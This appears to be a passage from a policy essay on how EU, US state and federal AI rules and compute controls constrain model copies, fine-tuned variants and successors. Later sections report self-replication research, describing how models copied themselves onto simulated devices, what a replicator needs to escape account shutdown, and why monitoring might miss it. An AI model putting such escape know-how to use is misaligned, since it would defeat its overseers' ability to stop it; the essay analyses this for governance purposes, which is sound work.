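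The rule applies only to outsiders who modify a model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, explains that any later training by the original provider belongs to the same model's lifecycle, however much computing power it takes. DeepSeek's own R1 would therefore count as further development of V3, and DeepSeek's duties would continue throughout that lifecycle. An outsider who becomes a provider has duties only for the modification.

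A long lineage could escape the rule altogether. Suppose ten developers in turn each add a tenth of the original model's training. The last model will have had twice as much training as the original, but none of the ten developers will have come close to the one-third threshold. Some lineages on Hugging Face are even longer, and most of their fine-tuning jobs are probably much smaller. Merging models is even less likely to reach the threshold.

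### California counts the total

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 30 times as many as were used to train V3. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

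Later training can therefore bring a model under the law. A developer that uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning reaches a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶, although neither stage would be enough alone. This matters more as companies put a larger share of their computing power into post-training. A small fine-tuning job adds almost nothing to the total.

If an outsider fine-tunes a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the variant's total also exceeds that threshold, but the outsider supplied almost none of the computing power. SB 53 places its duties on developers who have themselves used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. The strictest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A hobbyist or a small company can therefore make variants of a frontier model without taking on these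 duties.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the catastrophic risks that the law aims to prevent. One is a model evading the control of its developer or user, which could include copying itself to other machines. The law requires large developers to plan for these risks, but it doesn't limit how many copies of a model they run.

### New York dropped distillation

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its original version, signed in December 2025, came closest to regulating descent. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that this version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing power, and smaller models distilled from them.

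Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended act removed the distillation clause and the cost threshold. The act also replaced a test based on spending with California's $500 million revenue test. The first version could have covered a company that distills a frontier model into a successor using 10²⁴ FLOP of training, but the version that takes effect won't.

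The change makes the law easier to apply, because regulators can estimate the compute used in a training run from the number of chips and the time they ran, whereas unauthorized distillation is hard to prove. But it also removes a rule about what a successor inherits, and a distilled successor trained with little compute can be much more capable than that compute suggests.

The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* says the act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York. "Operating" could describe a running copy, but the model still has to exceed the training threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that models are a poor target for regulation because a system's risks increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. For example, OpenAI ran 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes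 problem, and training compute would have been the same if it had run only one.

### How Washington stopped two models

The US federal government has acted through executive powers instead of a law written for AI models. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites companies to give the government early access to their most advanced models. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* says the government can have up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, to assess a model before the company shares it with trusted partners. Models qualify through a classified benchmarking process, and the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing.

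On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, describes the directive as a halt to foreign use, but Americans also lost access to Fable 5. Anthropic restored both models on July 1.

The withdrawal stopped the models' running copies but left their weights in existence. Customers could not start new copies of either model for 19 days. The same models then returned, which would have been impossible if Anthropic had deleted their weights. Halting customers' use doesn't by itself prevent a company from fine-tuning the saved weights or training a successor. The directive's effect on reproduction resembled that of a temporary retirement imposed by the government.

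It worked because Anthropic had kept the weights private. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help once weights are public, but only if they target the right chokepoints. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that a series of Supreme Court rulings has sharply limited how the federal government can regulate open-weight models.

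OpenAI limited a release without a comparable public order. On June 26, it confirmed that GPT-5.6 would at first go only to a few organizations that the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI said it did not want this to become the norm. The government reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In an October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers.

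Analysts with different politics share this reading. The progressive Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in June. This reading fairly describes how the companies behaved, but an ordinary license has published conditions that an applicant can try to meet. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June action arbitrary because it lacked such conditions.

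Unlike a training threshold, a benchmark could identify a variant like R1, whose capabilities improved greatly with little further training. Because the test is classified, outsiders can't tell whether the government uses it this way.

### Bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed rules for all three forms, but none of these bills had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | What would trigger it | Forms it mainly reaches |
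|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Operation of the most powerful systems, with shutdown orders in emergencies | Running copies |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Copies offered to the public |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | More than 10²⁶ operations of training, and changes in how a company offers the model | Successors and the developer's own large variants |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Internal or public use, and the pace of development | Running copies and successors |
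| Ban on superintelligence | Capability | Successors, and any variant that becomes capable enough |

The Kill Switch Act is the most direct attempt to control copies. It would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Throttling could reduce the number or speed of streams without ending the service. But the switch would not reach open-weight copies on other people's machines.

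Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a company would need approval before it released an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes this as a formal version of the administration's current approach. The approval would come after training, when the successor already exists and the company may be running many copies internally.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) follows California in counting the developer's later fine-tuning toward the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It treats letting others copy or modify a model as deployment. It also lists opening a fine-tuning service, releasing the weights and adding a new feature as examples of changes that can require a new risk assessment. The developer would have to assess the decision to let outsiders make variants, but nobody would have to assess each variant.

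The same text would require large developers to decide whether a model is safe enough for internal use as well as for release. It lists theft of weights and loss of control among the incidents they must prepare for, which is relevant to both stolen copies and self-copying. One weakness is that regulators could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If better methods made training three times as efficient, a model that now needs 10²⁶ FLOP would need only 3.3 × 10²⁵ and would fall below the threshold. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues write that the new version contains no binding federal safety standards, so its details may differ from the July text.

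The SAFE AI Act goes furthest toward controlling successors before they exist. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, limit how fast a company's capabilities grow or what resources it puts into developing frontier models. The center could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

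Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal use too. This would cover copies that a release rule wouldn't, such as those of the unreleased model OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem. Emergency orders would be available almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. OpenAI releases several models a year, so several generations could pass before then.

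Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A ban based on capability would cover a sufficiently capable model or variant even if it was trained with too little compute to reach a compute threshold. But developers can't know exactly what a model will be able to do before they train it, so regulators would have to act on forecasts or wait until the model has been trained.

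Casar also said in November that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress, according to the magazine Reason. This ban would apply to how companies make successors and variants. Its limits would be hard to set because AI already does part of the work of building new models at Anthropic and OpenAI. A ban on fully automated research would allow this, but a ban on any AI contribution would stop nearly all current development.

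### What falls outside all of them

None of these laws or bills sets a general limit on the number of running copies. The EU comes closest, because the Commission can consider how many registered users a model has when it decides whether the model poses systemic risk. But the number of copies can grow without any increase in users, since a single user can run ten thousand agents and a developer can run more copies for its own research.

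The larger gap in the laws concerns small variants. Someone who fine-tunes or merges open-weight models at home stays below every compute threshold, and none of the laws requires that person to record which models the variant came from. Yet variants are the form best suited to evolution by natural selection. Müller and colleagues want adapters and merges to be reviewed, and Rana and Singh propose lineage records. Both measures would need rules that apply well below the size of a frontier training run.

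These instruments also don't explicitly ban releasing self-replicating agents, though even Boudry supports such a ban. The rules on loss of control give developers duties before and after an escape, but they help little once a copy is running on a machine without the owner's knowledge, especially if the developer can no longer shut it down.

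## Which of the three does control of compute constrain?

Laws on AI use computing power mostly to determine which models they cover. Governments and companies can also control computing power by deciding who gets chips and what runs on them. Such control constrains new frontier successors the most. It limits the total number of running copies but not which models they are copies of, and it hardly affects most fine-tuned variants.

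Control of compute constrains the three forms differently because they have different requirements. Running a copy of a model requires its weights and enough chips to hold them. Making a variant also requires the weights, but often only a few chips for a short time. Training a successor requires a huge number of chips but doesn't require anyone else's weights. An actor can therefore control compute without controlling weights, or the reverse. Someone who has downloaded Kimi K2.5 may have no hardware that can run it, and a rival with a million chips can't run a closed model without its weights.

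### Why chips are easier to control than models

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give the standard argument for governing AI through its hardware. Data, algorithms and trained models are information, which people can copy at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects with four useful properties:

- They are detectable, because a large training run needs thousands of specialized chips in a data center that uses a lot of electricity.
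- They are excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two users can't have the same capacity at the same time.
- They are quantifiable, since anyone with access can count them and measure their speed.
- Their supply chain is concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

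Sastry and colleagues rate computing power "high" for detectability, excludability, quantifiability and concentration. They rate a trained model "low" for detectability and quantifiability, "medium" for excludability, and "high" only for concentration, because few organizations can make a leading model. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can no longer exclude people from using them. As a precedent, the paper cites the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

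Chip design has become less concentrated since Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data center GPUs at over 90 percent. By the end of 2025, Google's own chips, called TPUs, had the computing capacity of almost 4 million Nvidia H100s, about a fifth of the world total. TSMC manufactures those chips too, so the manufacturing bottleneck remains.

### Who owns the world's AI chips

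Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at roughly 25 percent, or the equivalent of about 5 million H100s. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, less than any one of the leading American owners.

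The shares differ slightly when computing power is counted by location instead of ownership. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, including chips that China makes itself. This estimate uses customs records and production data, whereas the ownership figures rely mainly on sales, so the two Chinese shares are not directly comparable.

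The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that train the models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power. At the end of 2025, the five best-equipped developers were using the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s between them, if one adds up Epoch AI's median estimates:

| Developer | Computing power in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent confidence interval |
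|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that these five developers probably used less than half of the chips in operation. Other uses included running smaller developers' models, open-weight models, and systems that recommend posts and advertisements. A government could therefore cover most of the hardware by supervising the five largest chip owners, but probably less than half by supervising only the five developers.

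### Four levers

Governments can restrict chip sales, as the United States does with its export controls on China. After the United States tightened its rules on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, official Nvidia exports to China paused, and Huawei became the country's main source of AI computing power. In April 2026, Nvidia was preparing to export the more advanced H200.

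Smuggling weakens control of compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 A100s and H100s reached China in 2024 in breach of export controls, though the number is very uncertain. That is too few to close the gap with American companies, which have millions, but almost 50 times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3. If a single developer had obtained them all, it could have trained a large successor.

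Cloud companies control access to the chips they rent out, and can cut off a customer at once. This makes restricting rentals faster than banning sales, since a chip maker can't recall a chip it has sold. It also affects developers that own no hardware. Anthropic depends mainly on Amazon and Google, and has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, from its competitor xAI. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, and Epoch AI's 5 percent doesn't include those rented chips.

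Within a company, managers decide how to allocate the chips. Google says about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business. DeepMind shares the other half with uses such as recommendation systems. Allocation is the most precise of the levers, because a manager can hold back one training run without affecting other work, as OpenAI did in August 2026 when it kept its largest reinforcement learning run on hold. A limit on chip sales can't target one use, since the buyer can use the same chip for training, fine-tuning or inference.

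The last lever is electricity. Data centers need a grid connection or their own generators, and governments can refuse permission for either. Demand for power also reveals where the chips are. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that a data center as a whole typically draws about twice as much as its chips alone. This gives a rough idea of how conspicuous each form is:

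| Activity | Chips | Power | American homes using the same power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier successor in 2026 | 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 110,000 |
| Training DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 | 2.9 megawatts | 2,300 |
| Running a server with one loaded copy of V3 | 8 | 11 kilowatts | 9 |

Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 data centers worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Inspectors could visit all of these, but they could not look for every building that uses as much electricity as nine homes.

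### Successors need chips that are hard to hide

A frontier training run occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Its developer has to buy or rent them from a few companies, house them and power them. All four levers apply before the model exists. Sastry and colleagues consider this timing essential. They argue that rules on the use of AI can't prevent the most severe harms by themselves, because regulators can't find every copy of a finished model and a single copy of some models could do great damage.

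The gap between the United States and China suggests how strongly hardware limits the scale of training. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that only three of the roughly 60 largest sites are in China.

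Export controls have kept China's share of the world's chips small, but they haven't prevented its developers from training capable successors. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 topped the rankings of open-weight models, and Tom's Hardware describes it as evidence that a developer can make a frontier-class open model entirely on Chinese hardware. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found its hacking abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026. Researchers at Anthropic were testing GLM-5.2 by October, so China's best open model was at most eight months behind Opus 4.6 on these skills.

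Tom's Hardware cites a projection that the best American chips could be more than 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by 2027. A developer with weaker chips can use more of them or train for longer, but both are expensive, and chips in use for training can't run copies.

### Cheaper training and distillation

For any fixed level of capability, control of compute becomes a weaker constraint over time, partly because the supply of chips is growing. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold per year since 2022, but that period includes a surge in 2023. Juniewicz and You of Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, which is probably the better guide to the next few years.

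Better training methods have the same effect, because they reduce the number of operations needed to train a model. Suppose they make training three times as efficient each year. At the end of 2025, 100,000 H100s were about 0.5 percent of all the AI computing power sold. If supply also grows 2.5-fold a year, the share needed to train an equally capable model falls 7.5-fold annually, to 0.07 percent after one year and less than 0.01 percent after two. A control that only a handful of companies could escape at first would then have to cover hundreds of organizations.

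The threefold rate is an assumption, and progress may now be faster. METR tentatively found that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, which is some evidence of this, although METR measured capability, not efficiency. But the largest developers can use the same methods with more chips, so greater efficiency helps others reach last year's frontier without giving them the chips to match this year's. Control of compute can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability, which gives others time to prepare defenses, but it can't prevent that spread indefinitely.

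Distillation also saves computing power, because someone else has already trained the teacher. It helps least with a large successor, since Hintze considers it infeasible at present for the teacher to supply all the training text. Starting from open weights takes much less computing power, but it produces a variant rather than a successor.

Limits on chip purchases do little to prevent distillation, because the student model's developer doesn't need chips to run the teacher model and can buy its output from the owner instead. The relevant control is over access to the closed model, which the owner of the weights decides.

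### Training spread over many sites

A training run can be spread across several sites, but controls that depend on finding large data centers rely on it staying in one place. Liang reports that the sixty or so largest sites, including some still under construction, have a capacity equal to about 12 million H100s, or roughly 27 percent of the world's deployed AI computing power. Most chips are therefore in smaller facilities.

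Combining them is difficult because they have to exchange so much data. In the simplest arrangement, each site holds a copy of the weights and trains on its own part of the data. The sites then exchange and average their updates so that they all continue from the same weights. For a model the size of V3, an update at two bytes per weight is about 1,340 gigabytes. Sending it over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 18 minutes, but DeepSeek's cluster took only about 20 seconds per training step. If the sites exchanged updates over such a connection after every step, they would spend 98 percent of their time waiting.

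Developers can get around this by building faster connections or exchanging updates less often. At a terabit per second, the same exchange takes 11 seconds, and it can partly overlap with the calculations. With an exchange every 500 steps, the slow connection would add only about 11 percent to the training time. But the sites' weights drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them can produce a somewhat worse model.

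Large companies already use fast connections to train models across data centers, as Google did with Gemini 2.5, released in 2025. Training runs over the ordinary internet have remained much smaller. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens using machines on three continents. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per weight per token, this took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 took about 55 times as much, and a plausible frontier run in 2026 would take some 4,000 times as much.

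Prime Intellect's next model, INTELLECT-2, came out in 2025. It was a 32-billion-weight variant of an Alibaba model, which Prime Intellect improved through reinforcement learning on scattered computers. This kind of training suits slow connections because most of the work is running copies that attempt problems. The copies can send back short texts instead of huge updates, and they need new weights only occasionally. Large variants may therefore be easier than successors to train across many sites.

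Spreading a training run across many sites makes it harder to see but doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs. A developer who divided 100,000 H100s among 50 sites would have 2,000 at each, about as many as DeepSeek used for V3, and each site would need only 3 megawatts. Satellite images and electricity records would be much less useful for finding sites that small. Sales and rental records would still show who had acquired the 100,000 chips, unless the developer also hid the purchases behind many different buyers. The international registry of AI chips that Sastry and colleagues discuss would therefore work better against this tactic than a search for large buildings.

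Another of their proposals is to build chips that can exchange data at high speed with only a limited number of others. This would hamper training a successor far more than running a copy, which may need only eight chips. Methods that reduce communication between sites would also weaken such a limit. The paper acknowledges that some of its proposals still need fundamental research.

### Running copies share a fixed number of chips

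Every running copy needs memory and processing power, so the world's hardware limits how many can run at once. This limit matters in practice because demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, as Epoch AI found. When chips are scarce, an operator who wants more copies of one model usually has to run fewer of another.

But the limit applies to all models combined. An operator can replace one model with another on the same chips in minutes, and neither the chip maker nor the electricity company can choose which model runs. For example, after the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, the chips that had served them could run other models. To control which model runs, someone has to control the weights or inspect the work the chips do.

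A few unauthorized copies would also be hard to notice within the world's total computing power. Eight H200s can run a model the size of V3, and they make up less than one two-millionth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, measured by arithmetic throughput. Sastry and colleagues concede that it is extremely difficult to detect which computers are running individual copies, and that thieves could deploy a stolen closed model just as anyone can deploy an open one. They expect computing power to be more useful for identifying who has the largest capacity for inference.

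A cap on chips offers little protection against one running copy but much more against a million. At the efficiency of DeepSeek's service, a million streams of a V3-sized model at 100 tokens per second would take nearly 100,000 chips, as many as a frontier training run. Anyone trying to run that many copies of a stolen model would face the same obstacles as someone training a successor. An escaped model that broke into a large data center would have the hardware, but it would slow down or displace paying customers' work, and the operator could expel it after noticing.

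Even this limit doesn't apply to small models, which run on ordinary computers and phones whose processors nobody counts as AI chips. Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that such devices would not be suited to running the most powerful models, and they still aren't. But the models that fit on small devices keep getting more capable, so a gap in the controls that is harmless today could become serious.

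### Copying without permission

Research on AI systems that copy themselves tests how much protection these limits give. RepliBench, a benchmark published in 2025, tested models on the separate abilities they would need to copy themselves. In October 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reported results from Anthropic for cheap internet-connected devices such as TV boxes.

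A model with 9 billion weights got inference running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware tested. Models with up to 30 billion weights could complete many of the individual steps of replication, but made mistakes when they had to combine them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that in one test with eight simulated devices, GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials.

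Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Replicators that carry their own weights could follow soon after. They would probably spread slowly, with a doubling time of days, but would be hard to shut down because they would have no central point to switch off.

The results show less than the word "self-replicating" suggests. Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some security steps for the simplified tests. Saxton adds that the researchers regard the device results as an upper bound and write that they don't yet have "a full rogue replicator". Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) object that the experiments did not show a model copying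 itself, because the controlling model ran elsewhere.

That objection matters for control of compute because, if a model directs the spread from a data center, its owner or cloud company can stop it by shutting down the account. A replicator escapes this control only if the model being copied is also the one directing the spread. No model in these tests was both capable enough and small enough for that. GLM-5.2 could complete the sequence but was much too large for a TV box, and the models small enough for such hardware made too many mistakes.

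The hardware would also limit what the copies could do after spreading. Saxton reports that the researchers ran a model with 26 billion weights across 15 TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, and got 0.39 tokens per second, or about 34,000 per day. GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, so at this speed the same task would take three days to a month.

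Repeated doubling would not quickly make up for such slowness. If the number of groups doubled every three days, one group of boxes would become about 1,000 in a month. Their 15,000 boxes would together produce about 400 tokens per second, as much as four ordinary streams of a commercial model. A smaller model would run faster, and many household devices are more powerful than a cheap TV box. A slow replicator could also do harm without much thinking, as ordinary computer worms do. But such a population would have little of the intellectual power of 10,000 agents in a data center.

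Hintze found a similar relation between size and ability when he asked language models to write a genome that would let a tiny model reproduce. Five of nine leading models succeeded, as did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion weights. None of the eighteen models he ran locally, which had up to 30 billion weights, succeeded. In late 2026, then, models that are easy to hide still had trouble with the work of reproducing, and those that could do it mostly needed conspicuous hardware.

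Large models are hard to move or run unnoticed. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, cybersecurity experts say that transferring hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably attract attention. One of them, Watkins, thinks that anything as powerful as Claude Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself at present because of the resources it would need. Hintze also thinks that a current large model would be easy to detect if it spread covertly, but adds that better hardware and algorithms may change this.

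This reassurance is sound for ordinary offices but weaker for data centers, where large transfers are routine. It also depends on somebody monitoring the transfers. The shortage of suitable machines is a stronger protection, because a model that needs eight data center chips can run in far fewer places than one that needs only a TV box.

### Variants depend on access to the weights

Fully fine-tuning a V3-sized model on 10 million tokens takes less than two chip-hours of arithmetic. Training an adapter takes fewer chips, and merging two models involves little more than reading and writing files. No realistic limit on chip sales, cloud accounts or electricity could prevent any of these methods, because anyone who can run the parent model has most of the hardware they need.

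Catching such work would require monitoring small businesses and private computers. Sastry and colleagues advise against this, and one of the safeguards they propose is to exclude small-scale computing from compute governance, partly to protect privacy. They also acknowledge that further training that uses little compute can make a model less safe. Their framework therefore deliberately leaves small variants uncontrolled, and other measures have to deal with the risk.

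The obvious alternative to controlling compute is controlling the weights, which works only as long as they stay private. For models with public weights, Müller and colleagues' proposal to review adapters and merges would have to work through sites where people share them, such as Hugging Face, rather than through chip makers.

Theft of a model's weights, like publication, lets people who did not train the model make variants of it. A thief who obtains the weights of a frontier model avoids a training run that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and can then make small variants for little more than the cost of setting up the hardware. Chip controls would still limit how many copies the thief could run at once, but they would do almost nothing to limit how many variants the thief could make, one after another, on the same machines.

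Variants made with a lot of reinforcement learning are an exception. Making R1 and R1-Zero took the equivalent of three days on the whole cluster that trained V3, and Composer 2.5 may have taken more computing power than its parent. Work on this scale requires a supplier, a budget and a data center, just as training a successor does. But the necessary hardware is spreading. Huawei claims, according to Tom's Hardware, that a cluster of only 1,000 of its own chips handled post-training that updates all the weights of DeepSeek's V4, a leading Chinese model. As developers put more effort into post-training, control of compute will constrain more of the variants that matter most, but it still won't constrain small fine-tuning jobs.

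| Form | Binding constraint | What would loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier successor | Tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months | More efficient training, a larger supply of chips, distillation; training over many sites would make the chips harder to find |
| Copies of a large model | Access to the weights for the first copy, the number of chips for large numbers of copies | Publication or theft of the weights, cheaper inference, more chips |
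| Copies of a small open-weight model | For ordinary use, almost none; for copying without permission, the model's limited abilities | More capable small models, more powerful household devices |
| Variant made by light fine-tuning, an adapter or merging | Access to the weights | Publication or theft of the weights, open fine-tuning services |
| Variant made by large-scale reinforcement learning | Access to the weights and hundreds or thousands of chips for days or longer | The same as for light fine-tuning, plus cheaper inference and training over many sites |
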